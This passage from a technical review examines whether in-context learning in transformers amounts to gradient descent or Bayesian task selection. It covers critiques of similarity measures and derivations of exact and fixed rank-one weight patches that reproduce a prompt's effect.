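On SST2, the smaller model with demonstrations correctly answered 91.8% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected, but this is less impressive than it looks because it answered 92.7% of all queries correctly. Two unrelated methods could overlap that much if one of them is nearly always right. The overlap is still some evidence, because the queries that the model got wrong without demonstrations or fine-tuning are probably harder than average. On SST5 the gap is large, with 66.7% of the corrected queries answered correctly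 against 45.0% of all queries.

Demonstrations also raised the smaller model's accuracy more than this particular fine-tuning did. On SST2, the model scored 70.5% with neither, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. On AGNews, the figures were 46.3%, 65.3% and 79.2%.

Dai and colleagues also added a running average of earlier values to attention, by analogy with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step in gradient descent. In a model with 350 million weights, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the running average also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note was already known to help language models, so the gain can be explained without the analogy. They also acknowledge that their derivation leaves out the softmax and that standard attention may work in a more complex way.

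### The same scores in untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found problems in two of the measures. For changes in attention output, Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length 1 before taking differences. Deutch and colleagues show that this can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, two unrelated random changes to an output vector $z$, each about 1.7 times as long as $z$, have a cosine of zero. After rescaling, they score 0.25 because part of $z$ is left over in both differences. That is higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported for the two models. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average score for the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

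The measure for attention scores had a different fault. It compared the scores themselves instead of how they had changed, so two methods that barely alter the model would look similar because both stay close to the starting point. Comparing the changes lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.27.

Their most telling test used a network whose weights were still random. Such a network can't learn from a prompt, because in-context learning appears only through training. If it gets the same similarity scores as the trained model, the scores can't be measuring a learning algorithm that training produced. Deutch and colleagues ran this test on five of the six tasks with the corrected measures:

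| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Change in attention output, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention scores, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in attention scores, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention output, the untrained network does as well as the trained one or better on every task except CB. For attention scores, the trained model is ahead on three tasks, and on SST5 by a wide margin, so the table doesn't support Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. Training makes the attention scores change in a somewhat more similar way, but the similarity in attention output seems to come from the architecture.

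Deutch and colleagues also point out that in-context learning and fine-tuning differ in how information flows. In a forward pass, the demonstrations' effect on layer 5, for example, depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the model first makes a prediction, and the training procedure then passes the error back down from the top, so the change to layer 5 also depends on all the layers above. A forward pass hasn't computed those layers yet when it reaches layer 5. The problem doesn't arise in most of the regression work, where the small model has a single layer and its gradient has a simple formula.

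Deutch and colleagues then tried a version of gradient descent without this problem. It uses the model's final unembedding matrix to turn each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, and changes only that layer's weights to reduce the error. With the corrected measures, its average similarity to in-context learning was 0.17 for attention output and 0.34 for attention scores, compared with 0.10 and 0.27 for ordinary fine-tuning. These scores are still low. The new method's gradients were also much larger than ordinary ones, and the researchers could not rule out that this explains the improvement.

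### Two hypotheses and the order of examples

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. The universal hypothesis is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any well-defined task and any weights that ordinary pretraining produces. The existence hypothesis is that, for a given task, some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent. The constructions and the regression experiments support the existence hypothesis. Shen and colleagues argue that they provide little support for the universal one, because the networks in the experiments were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, while language models are trained on ordinary text.

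Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, an open-weight language model whose token vectors have 4,096 entries. If inputs and outputs each took up a vector of that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This rules out the construction as literally written, but it is weaker evidence than it seems against the model performing the same computation, because the zeros depend on which coordinates hold the input and which hold the output. A network that stored the same information along rotated directions would perform the same computation with hardly any zeros.

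They also object to how the construction handles the step size. When the error is an average over demonstrations, the constructed output matrix has to contain the step size divided by the number of demonstrations. That number changes from prompt to prompt, but the weights stay fixed. With no demonstrations, the construction would divide by zero.

Their main argument is that in-context learning is not batch gradient descent, because language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations in a prompt. If in-context learning is equivalent to a training algorithm, a model with demonstrations in its prompt always gives the same output as the model trained on those demonstrations, so reordering them must change both outputs by the same amount. Batch gradient descent adds up the gradients from all the examples before it takes a step, so their order makes no difference.

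Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in 10 different orders and measured how much its next-token probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same orders. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than with fine-tuning, and the results for Qwen-7B and GPT-J were similar.

Deutch and colleagues had already replied to a 2023 version of this argument. Gradient descent can process examples one at a time, and then their order matters. Suppose the small model from the doubling example starts at $m = 0$ and is trained with a step size of 0.1 on the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 6), which no single multiplier fits. One batch step gives $m = 1.4$ in either order. Taking the examples one at a time gives 1.32 if (1, 2) comes first and 1.28 if (2, 6) does. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their models one example at a time, so the argument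 about batches doesn't apply to their experiments.

Shen and colleagues tested two sequential methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found both much less sensitive to order than the prompted model. But they measured sensitivity every 20 passes through the examples, over 200 passes, and it faded as training went on. A forward pass processes the demonstrations only once, and fine-tuning for a single pass, as Dai and colleagues did, might preserve more of the effect of order. The order test therefore refutes an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent and makes an equivalence with long sequential training unlikely.

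### Comparing what the models output

Shen and colleagues then compared the outputs of a prompted LLaMA-7B with those of fine-tuned copies on AGNews, CB, SST-2 and RTE, another task about whether one text follows from another. They used one, two, four or eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single late or middle layer, which stood in for the small model that the regression studies place inside the transformer.

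One of their measures is token overlap, the share of the ten most probable next tokens that two conditions have in common. As a baseline, they compared the prompted model with itself when the same demonstrations came in a different order. The overlap between the prompted model and each fine-tuned version was consistently smaller, so reordering a prompt changes the output less than replacing it with fine-tuning does.

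The result is hard to interpret, however, because fine-tuned models also overlapped little with one another. Two copies trained on the same AGNews examples, but with different step sizes and numbers of passes, usually shared few of their top tokens. The low overlap therefore shows that the prompt did not match these particular runs, but it does not rule out a match with some other form of gradient descent.

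Accuracy gives clearer evidence. Fine-tuning on eight examples did poorly, and it took hundreds of examples to reach accuracies comparable to those of a prompt with only a few:

| Accuracy of LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on | AGNews | CB | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 512 examples | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. With a single demonstration, a different fine-tuned version roughly matched the prompted model on each dataset. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning on AGNews stayed about the same across four models, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion weights to LLaMA-7B.

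Shen and colleagues accept that the universal hypothesis may be too strong, and that a more reasonable one might apply only to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations, though they could not say which. They also could not test every subset of the weights that might act as the small model, because there are far too many. Their results leave room for a restricted form of the claim, but the regression experiments alone are not enough to support it.

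### Recognising a task learned in training

Eight examples do much more in a prompt than in fine-tuning, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the model recognises the task from the demonstrations and then uses what it already knows about it. The Alignment Forum post makes the same point about a prompt of questions on capital cities, from which the model learns only that it should answer truthfully, when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. In regression, by contrast, the prompt contains everything the network needs to find the rule.

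Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had proposed an account of this kind a year before Dai and colleagues. A long document usually keeps to one topic and style, so a model that is good at predicting its next word has to work out what sort of document it is reading. They call this hidden property a latent concept. Given a prompt with demonstrations, the model infers the concept that the examples share in the same way. In simplified form, its prediction is an average over the concepts $c$ that it learned in training:

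$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}, c)$$

The demonstrations affect the prediction through $P(c \mid \text{prompt})$, which Bayes' rule computes from how common the concept $c$ was in training and how well it fits the demonstrations.

Suppose that, before reading the capitals prompt, a model has learned the relations "capital" and "largest city" and gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Tokyo, Santiago and Paris fit both relations, so the probabilities don't change, and for "Australia:" the model gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%. Adding "Turkey: Ankara" to the prompt favors "capital", because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul. If "largest city" would produce Ankara only one time in a hundred, the probability of "capital" rises above 99%. One well-chosen example is enough because the model is choosing between relations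 it has already learned.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one token at a time. So in-context learning doesn't depend on the algebra of attention that Dai and colleagues relied on. The experiments also reproduced some puzzling features of large models, including sensitivity to the order of examples and cases where a model did better with no examples than with several.

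The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several later developments of the account. One analysis it covers bounds the in-context error by $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components in a mixture model and $\tau$ is the context length. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 to 10,000 components only doubles the context needed for the same bound.

The Bayesian account and the gradient-descent account don't always compete. If the coefficients of a linear rule come from a normal distribution and the answers contain normally distributed noise, the Bayesian prediction is exactly ridge regression with the right penalty. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to interpret its own regression model as Bayesian. Akyürek and colleagues' networks matched ridge regression with the optimal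 penalty, so they were also close to the Bayesian answer, and gradient steps are one way to approximate it. The gradient-descent account describes how a network computes the answer that the Bayesian account specifies. For language models, the disagreement is mostly about whether the demonstrations select a rule already learned in training or fit a new one.

Language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations, which is evidence against the Bayesian account as well as against batch gradient descent, since a Bayesian learner that treats demonstrations as interchangeable would ignore their order. Another test uses what statisticians call the martingale property. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. If we draw the next answer at those odds, add it to the prompt and ask again, a Bayesian learner's new probability may be higher or lower, but it must still average 70%, because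 answers drawn from its own predictions give it no new information about the task. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites evidence from the same year that language models violate this property and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. For its own purposes, *AutoElicit* treats this as a question to test separately for each task.

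### Two mechanisms in one network

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) suggests that the same architecture can both select a known rule and work out a new one. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers varied the number of chains, $K$, used in training.

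A network can predict such a sequence well in two ways. It can identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use the stored table for that chain. Or it can count, within the sequence itself, which states have followed the present one, and predict from those counts. Identification needs a shorter sequence but works only for chains from training, while counting also works for new ones. (The networks also went through cruder versions of both methods, which used only how often each state occurred.)

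The method a network ended up with depended on $K$. Networks memorised the chains when $K$ was small and learned to count when it was large. At intermediate values, they learned to count first but later switched to memorising, and so lost the ability to handle new chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary of this middle range to which circuit forms faster during training, and the upper boundary to how many chains the network can reliably store.

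They also traced the two methods to different parts of the computation by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. Counting relies on an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what came next. For identification, the network pools information from the whole sequence into an internal representation of the chain, which changes how later layers respond.

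The two circuits give different evidence about whether a network acts on a rule it reads from the prompt. When the network identifies a chain, the transition table is already in the weights and the sequence only selects it. When the network counts, the weights contain no table for that chain, so the network computes each prediction from the sequence. Only the method of counting is fixed in the weights, much as the method of gradient descent was in the regression construction. These networks were not trained on text, so the result shows what transformers can do but leaves open how much language models rely on each method.

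One recent test on language models fits the selection account. Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose demonstrations shared a factual relation, and corrupted versions in which they did not. They then copied part of the activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Copying all the other dimensions recovered none of it. When they copied in the activations for a different relation, the model's answers moved towards that relation. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. If the model selects a known relation, one would expect it to have a compact signal for which relation to apply. Tang and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism that produces this signal.

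Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) revisit the gradient account in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, with newer models and a different kind of prompt. Their prompt contains eight outputs that the model has already produced for one input, a score for each, and a request for a better one. They compared its effect with that of one fine-tuning step of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more probable. The models were Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion).

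The prompt and the fine-tuning step changed the probabilities of the eight outputs in similar directions, with a cosine above 0.45 for every model and task. The models were using the scores. On tasks based on reading comprehension and mathematics, the rank correlation between an output's score and its change in probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, and it fell to about zero when Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores. But any method that favours high-scoring outputs would move the probabilities in roughly the same direction as REINFORCE, so the cosine can't show which method the models use. Kaneko and Baldwin claim only a structural analogy. Their proof of an exact match requires a single layer of linear attention, scores with their average subtracted, and an output matrix equal to the identity.

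## The exact equivalence between a prompt and a weight update

Kaneko and Baldwin's proof of an exact match covers only a single layer of linear attention. Dherin and colleagues prove an exact match for ordinary attention, with softmax and any number of heads. They show that for any prompt and any query, some change to the MLP's weights can replace the prompt. This change is the exact patch for that prompt and query. Unlike Kaneko and Baldwin, they do not show that a learning rule produces the change.

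### Deriving the patch

We first consider a single transformer block without the residual connection, so the MLP's output is the block's output. At the final position, the attention layer produces a vector, which the MLP first multiplies by the matrix $W$. We write this attention output as $a$ when the model is given the query alone and as $a + d$ when it is given the query with the context, so $d$ is everything the context contributes at this position.

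With the context, the MLP's first multiplication gives $W(a+d)$. Without it, the result is only $Wa$. To make up the difference, we need a matrix $\Delta$ such that

$$(W + \Delta)\,a = W(a + d), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \Delta a = W d$$

One solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because $a^\top a$ equals $\lVert a \rVert^2$, so multiplying $\Delta$ by $a$ leaves exactly $Wd$. The nonlinear function and the second matrix of the MLP then receive the same numbers as before and give the same output. That is the whole proof for one block, and its only condition is that $a$ is not zero.

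A small example has two-dimensional vectors:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the MLP computes $W(a+d) = (1, 2)$. Without it, the result is $(1, 0)$. Here $Wd = (0, 2)$ and $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 1$, so the patch and the patched matrix are

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

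Multiplying the patched matrix by $a$ gives $(1, 2)$, as required.

The patch is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. A matrix this simple can capture a long prompt's effect on the MLP at any one position because the MLP takes only one vector as input there, however much text attention used to produce it.

The derivation does not depend on how attention computes $a$ and $d$, so it also holds with softmax, which breaks the link between attention and gradient descent for regression. Dherin and colleagues note that one could even replace attention with a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, or any other layer that takes context into account.

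Many other matrices would also work, because the equation $\Delta a = Wd$ determines only what the patch does to $a$. In the example, any matrix whose first column is $(0, 2)$ will do. Dherin and colleagues choose the patch with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and prove that it is unique. It is unique because each row of the patch must have a certain dot product with $a$, and the shortest vector with a given dot product points along $a$. The smallest patch therefore does not change the effect of $W$ on any vector orthogonal to $a$.

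### Why each query needs its own patch

Suppose that a different query gives the attention output $a' = (0, 1)$ without the context. The patch from the example turns this vector into $(0, 0)$, so the patched model behaves as if it had never had a prompt. In general, the patch adds to the result for a new query the vector

$$\Delta a' = \frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\; W d$$

An entry in the fast-weight memory that linear attention builds behaves this way, with $a$ as the key and $Wd$ as the stored value. The following table compares this behavior with what the context would contribute if it added the same $d$ for every query.

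| Attention output without the context | Added by the patch | Added by the context |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the original query | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

The smallest patch adds the correct vector for the original query, nothing for the second, twice the correct vector for the third, and a vector in the opposite direction for the last. A larger patch, the matrix with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, is correct for both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but still adds too much for $(2, 0)$.

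The assumption that $d$ stays the same may also fail, because attention depends on the query vector. A model may gather different information from the capitals prompt when it ends in "Peru:" than when it ends in "Egypt:". Dherin and colleagues conclude that no single change to the weights can exactly represent a context in a general transformer block, and they turn to fixed patches that do so approximately. An answer longer than one token needs a new exact patch for each token, because each new token is a new query with a longer context.

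### Residual connections and deeper networks

In a real block, the vector that enters the MLP also travels around it and joins the MLP's output in the residual stream. A patch to $W$ corrects only what goes through the MLP. Around it, the original model carries $a + d$ and the patched model carries $a$. To close the gap, Dherin and colleagues change a bias, a constant vector that some MLPs add to their output, by exactly $d$:

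$$(a + d) + \text{MLP}_{W}(a + d) \;=\; a + \text{MLP}_{W+\Delta}(a) + d$$

In the example, the original model adds the MLP's output to $(1, 1)$. The patched model adds the same output to $(1, 0)$, and the bias supplies the missing $(0, 1)$.

The vector patch is an activation from the run with the context, copied into the weights. Dherin and colleagues remark that it is functionally the same as adding a task vector, an activation that researchers take from a prompt with demonstrations and insert into another run. The inside of the MLP could be handled the same way. Many MLPs have another bias just after the multiplication by $W$, and adding $Wd$ to it would make the matrix patch unnecessary. So we can describe the effect of a prompt either as a change to a matrix or as a set of vectors added during the computation.

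For a stack of blocks, one patches the first so that its output matches the run with the context. The second block then receives the same input as in that run, so the same formula applies to it, and likewise to each later block. Dherin and colleagues checked this with a 10-block transformer trained on linear regression with two variables, comparing the patched network without the context to the original network with it. The block outputs agreed to about $10^{-6}$, a gap that rounding could produce, and the two networks' error curves coincided throughout training.

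Innocenti welcomed an earlier version of the result in the blog post *In-Context Learning Demystified?* but noted that it didn't consider several blocks or the generation of more than one token. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, added that it covered only the last position in the sequence and that its residual connection was nonstandard, because the MLP received the output of attention without the block's input added to it.

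Innocenti and Achour remove all of these limits except the restriction to one generated token. Let $f$ be the full input to the MLP without the context and $g_i$ its full input at position $i$ with the context, after any normalisation. The patch is then $W(g_i - f)f^\top / \lVert f \rVert^2$, the same form as before. Their version applies to any block, including blocks that rescale vectors before each part, as is usual in language models. In a network with five blocks, again trained on regression with two variables, the patched and original outputs matched closely.

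The patched block always takes the last token alone as input, even when it must match the original block's output at an earlier position $i$. The patch must then also make up for any difference between the last token and the one at position $i$. With the capitals prompt, a suitably patched first block could take the final colon as input and output what the original block computes for "Japan".

### Patching Gemma and Falcon

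Many current language models have no biases to add the vector patch to. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to such models. Three of its four authors also worked on the original proof, so it is not independent confirmation, though anyone can check the algebra.

Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, has a gated MLP. It multiplies its input by two matrices, applies a nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiplies the two together entry by entry. Each matrix gets a rank-one patch of the usual form. After a third matrix, the model normalises the result to a vector $h$ and multiplies each entry by a learned scale $m$ before adding it to the residual stream. This scale can do the work of the missing bias if each of its entries changes by

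$$\Delta m_i = \frac{d_i}{h_i}$$

The scaled output then grows by $\Delta m_i\, h_i = d_i$, which is what the residual stream lacks.

Dividing by $h_i$ amplifies rounding errors when $h_i$ is close to zero. If $d_i$ is 1 and $h_i$ is 0.01, the scale must change by 100. If rounding in the patched run then turns 0.01 into 0.011, the block adds 1.1 instead of 1. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore devised a more stable version that puts most of the change into the third matrix and only a small remainder into the scale.

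Their algorithm first runs the original model with the full context and records the output of every block. It then goes through the blocks again without the context and computes the patch that makes each block's output match the recorded one. Each patched block passes its actual output to the next, so later patches can correct earlier rounding errors.

The main test used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. For every token of the answer, the team recomputed the patches to absorb the prompt and all the tokens generated so far, then compared the patched model's most probable next token with the original model's. If the two differed, they continued with the original model's choice so that the mismatch did not affect later comparisons.

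| Model and number format | Tokens that agree |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 32-bit | 100% |
| Gemma 3, bfloat16 | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3, bfloat16, stable version | 100% |
| Falcon-7B, bfloat16 | 100% |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Falcon doesn't normalise the MLP's output, so its patches avoid the risky division and need no stable version. The method also worked on the 4-billion-weight Gemma model when the context included an image.

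The experiment shows that the patches can be computed for real models with real prompts and still work at the limited precision of ordinary hardware. The 87.5% figure reflects rounding error and does not count against the theorem. The perfect scores are not evidence that models learn from their prompts in any particular way, because the algorithm constructs each patch to reproduce a recorded run.

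Goldwaser and colleagues also state a general condition for a patch to exist. It must be possible to change the MLP's weights to imitate any change in its input and to add any vector to its output. Most common designs meet this condition, including Llama and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of several parallel MLPs. A block that normalises the MLP's output without a learned scale would not meet it. For example, if the normalised output always has length 1, a patch can move it by at most 2, which is too little if the context contributed a vector of length 5. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no model in use with this design.

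### The gradient-descent form

Dherin and colleagues also describe how the exact patch builds up as the context gets longer. Let $a_i$ be the attention output when the model has the first $i$ tokens of the context, so that $a_0 = a$, and let $W_i$ be the weight matrix with the patch for those tokens. One more token changes it by

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W\,(a_{i+1} - a_i)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

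They then write this as a step of gradient descent with step size $1/\lVert a \rVert^2$. The loss is $L_i(V) = \text{trace}(D_i^\top V)$, where $D_i = W(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a^\top$ and $V$ is the matrix being adjusted. This loss multiplies each entry of $D_i$ by the matching entry of $V$ and adds up the products, so its gradient with respect to $V$ is $D_i$.

Suppose the context in the earlier example has two tokens, which move the attention output from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ and then to $(1, 1)$. The loss for each token is minus the lower-left entry of the matrix. A gradient step of size 1 raises that entry by 1, so after two steps it is 2, as in the patch.

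This loss is defined by the direction of the token's weight update, whereas the loss in the regression construction measures error against correct answers. If the first token's update had pointed the other way, the loss would have the opposite sign and the step would reduce it just as well. Any sequence of matrices, even a random one, can be written as gradient descent on some series of losses of this kind, and Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form is algebraic.

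Goldwaser and colleagues derive a similar form for newer architectures, but its steps resemble token-by-token learning even less. Every step's update to the output matrix uses the MLP activation from the run with the full context, so the first step already depends on the last token.

Dherin and colleagues also break the patch down by removing the context's tokens one at a time from the front. The final matrix is then $W$ multiplied by a series of matrices, one for each token, and they suggest that studying these could lead to a formal theory of how parts of a prompt interact. But each token's matrix depends on every token after it and on the query, so we can infer little about the matrix for "Tokyo" in one prompt from its matrix in another.

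To test whether the patches resemble real fine-tuning, the researchers took a one-block transformer already trained on regression and computed the exact patch for a growing number of demonstrations. They also fine-tuned a copy by gradient descent on the same demonstrations, one at a time, changing only $W$. The test error fell in a very similar way in both cases, and the two changes to $W$ pointed in similar directions.

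This finding could have come out otherwise, so it is more informative about learning than the agreement to $10^{-6}$. The exact patch depends on the query, which a fine-tuning step never uses. But the experiment, like most of the regression work, used a network trained on the same family of problems as the test, and it had two variables and one block. Repeating the experiment with random weights, the control that Deutch and colleagues used, would show how much of the alignment comes from training.

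Another experiment replaced attention with a recurrent network of comparable size. With attention, each additional demonstration changed the patch less, until the changes were close to zero, but with the recurrent network the changes stayed large and erratic. Dherin and colleagues think this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

The patch formula holds equally for both networks, so the difference must come from the vectors that each produces from the context. We would also expect the steady decline from any layer that takes a weighted average, since one more item hardly changes an average over a hundred. The LSTMs that Xie and colleagues trained did learn in context.

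### What follows from the equivalence

An exact patch exists for any prompt and any weights, trained or not. Its existence therefore can't explain why in-context learning appears during training, why larger models are better at it, or why three demonstrations of capitals help with "Egypt:" when three unrelated sentences do not.

A block meets the condition stated by Goldwaser and colleagues if its weights can be changed to add any vector to its output, so a patch can reproduce any target. Suppose we record a run on the capitals prompt ending in "Egypt:" and compute patches that absorb everything before the colon. The patched model then reads only the colon and outputs "Cairo". If the recorded run ends in "Peru:" instead, the patched model reads the same colon and outputs "Lima". In both cases the patches contain the name of the country as well as the rule for answering with its capital.

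The theorem lets us absorb any subset of the context into the weights. We could remove the demonstrations and keep "Egypt:", or remove "Egypt" and keep the demonstrations. The first patch replaces the rule and the second replaces the input to which the rule applies, but both use the same formula and are equally exact. An exact patch therefore doesn't show that the text it replaces acts as a rule, since the word "Egypt" has one too.

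The patch also does not show where in the network the prompt has its effect. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that the final block alone could in theory absorb the whole context. The earlier blocks would then process only a colon, and one patched MLP would have to supply the answer. In practice, patching only the last block caused numerical problems, while patching the last few worked well. GPT-J is another example. Its attention and MLP run in parallel within each block, so the MLP does not receive attention's output from the same block, yet a patch to the MLP's weights can still substitute for attention's contribution.

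Computing a patch requires $d$, and the only way to get $d$ is to run attention on the context. By then the original model can continue without a patch, and it does. Goldwaser and colleagues call their framework descriptive and write that it does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm during normal use. But they also write that models "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context", which is a stronger description than their proof supports.

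For a single query, "the prompt changed the weights" still describes what reaches the rest of the MLP as well as "the prompt changed the input" does, just as changing either of two numbers could raise their product from 6 to 12. The two descriptions differ over several queries. Weights are the same for every input, which is part of what makes a rule encoded in them operative, but an exact patch changes with the input and has to be recomputed each time.

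Model editing changes a trained model's weights to alter particular facts. ROME, a 2022 editing method, also makes rank-one changes to MLP weights, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that such methods intervene on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its prompt. The shared form is weak evidence for this, because a rank-one matrix is the simplest change that gives one chosen output for one input vector. An editing method designed to do that would have the same form whether or not it was related to in-context learning.

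Researchers can still use the equivalence to translate statements about prompts into statements about weights. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) studies a method that repeatedly revises the prompts of several cooperating language models. It treats each revision as a weight update that depends on the input, and proves that these updates shrink as revision continues. The equivalence alone does not imply this, so the proof also assumes that a single edit matters less as the prompt grows longer.

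## Replacing a prompt with one fixed change to the weights

An exact patch works for only one query, but to replace a prompt permanently, a single change to the weights would have to work for every query. Whether such a change exists depends on how the prompt's contribution varies between queries.

### When one matrix works for every query

In a single block without a residual connection, $a$ is the attention output for the query alone, and $d$ is what the context adds to it. A patch $M$ replaces the context if $Ma = Wd$. Both $a$ and $d$ depend on the query, so a fixed patch has to satisfy this equation for every query. This is possible only if $Wd$ is a linear function of $a$. For example, if one query's $a$ is the sum of two others', its $Wd$ must be the sum of theirs.

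In the earlier example, $W$ doubled the second entry of a vector and left the first as it was. The query $a = (1, 0)$ had $d = (0, 1)$, so $Wd = (0, 2)$. Suppose that another query has $a = (0, 1)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, which gives $Wd = (1, 0)$. One matrix works for both, with the two values of $Wd$ as its columns:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix also determines what the patch adds for every other query. For $a = (1, 1)$, it adds $(0, 2) + (1, 0) = (1, 2)$. If the context contributes nothing to that query, the patch should add $d = (0, 0)$ instead, so no matrix can satisfy all three queries.

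The usual compromise is the least-squares matrix. When the vectors $a_i$ of the sample queries span the whole space, it is

$$M = \Big(\sum_i W d_i\, a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \\ \tfrac43 & -\tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Query | Needed | Added by the compromise | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1/3, 4/3) | (−1/3, −2/3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2/3, −2/3) | (−1/3, −2/3) |
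| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |

The compromise misses on all three queries by the same distance, about 0.75, whereas the previous matrix was exactly right for two of them.

The fit to those two queries was not evidence that the context acts linearly, because two columns can match any two targets. More generally, if the vectors have $n$ entries, a matrix can match $n$ queries exactly, whatever the context contributed to them, as long as no query's $a$ is a linear combination of the others. A fixed patch therefore has to be tested on queries that weren't used to compute it.

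A residual connection makes the condition stricter. The vector patch that corrects the path around the MLP is the same for every query, so it is exact only if $d$ is also the same for every query. The best fixed vector in the example is the average of the three values of $d$, which is $(1/3, 1/3)$, and this does not equal $d$ for any of the queries.

There is at least one case in which a fixed patch is exact. Dherin and colleagues work out their equations for linear attention with hand-picked weights, on regression prompts. There, $a$ is just the query token $(x, 0)$, and $W$ is a single row, $(\omega_0, -1)$, where $\omega_0$ plays the part of the small model's starting weight. In the doubling example, with a step size of 0.1, the context contributes

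$$Wd = 0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4)\,x = x$$

This is linear in the query, so the fixed patch $M = (1, 0)$ works for every $x$. It raises the first entry of $W$ from 0 to 1, the same change that one step of gradient descent on the two demonstrations would make to the small model. For this network, then, putting the demonstrations in the prompt is equivalent to making this lasting change to the weights.

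### Static patches from sample queries

For ordinary attention, Dherin and colleagues compute the exact patch for each of a set of sample queries, then use least squares to find the single matrix that best fits all the patches. They call this matrix a "thought patch". They tested it on a one-block transformer trained on linear regression, using between 1 and 100 sample queries to compute the patch, and measured the error on 100 other queries.

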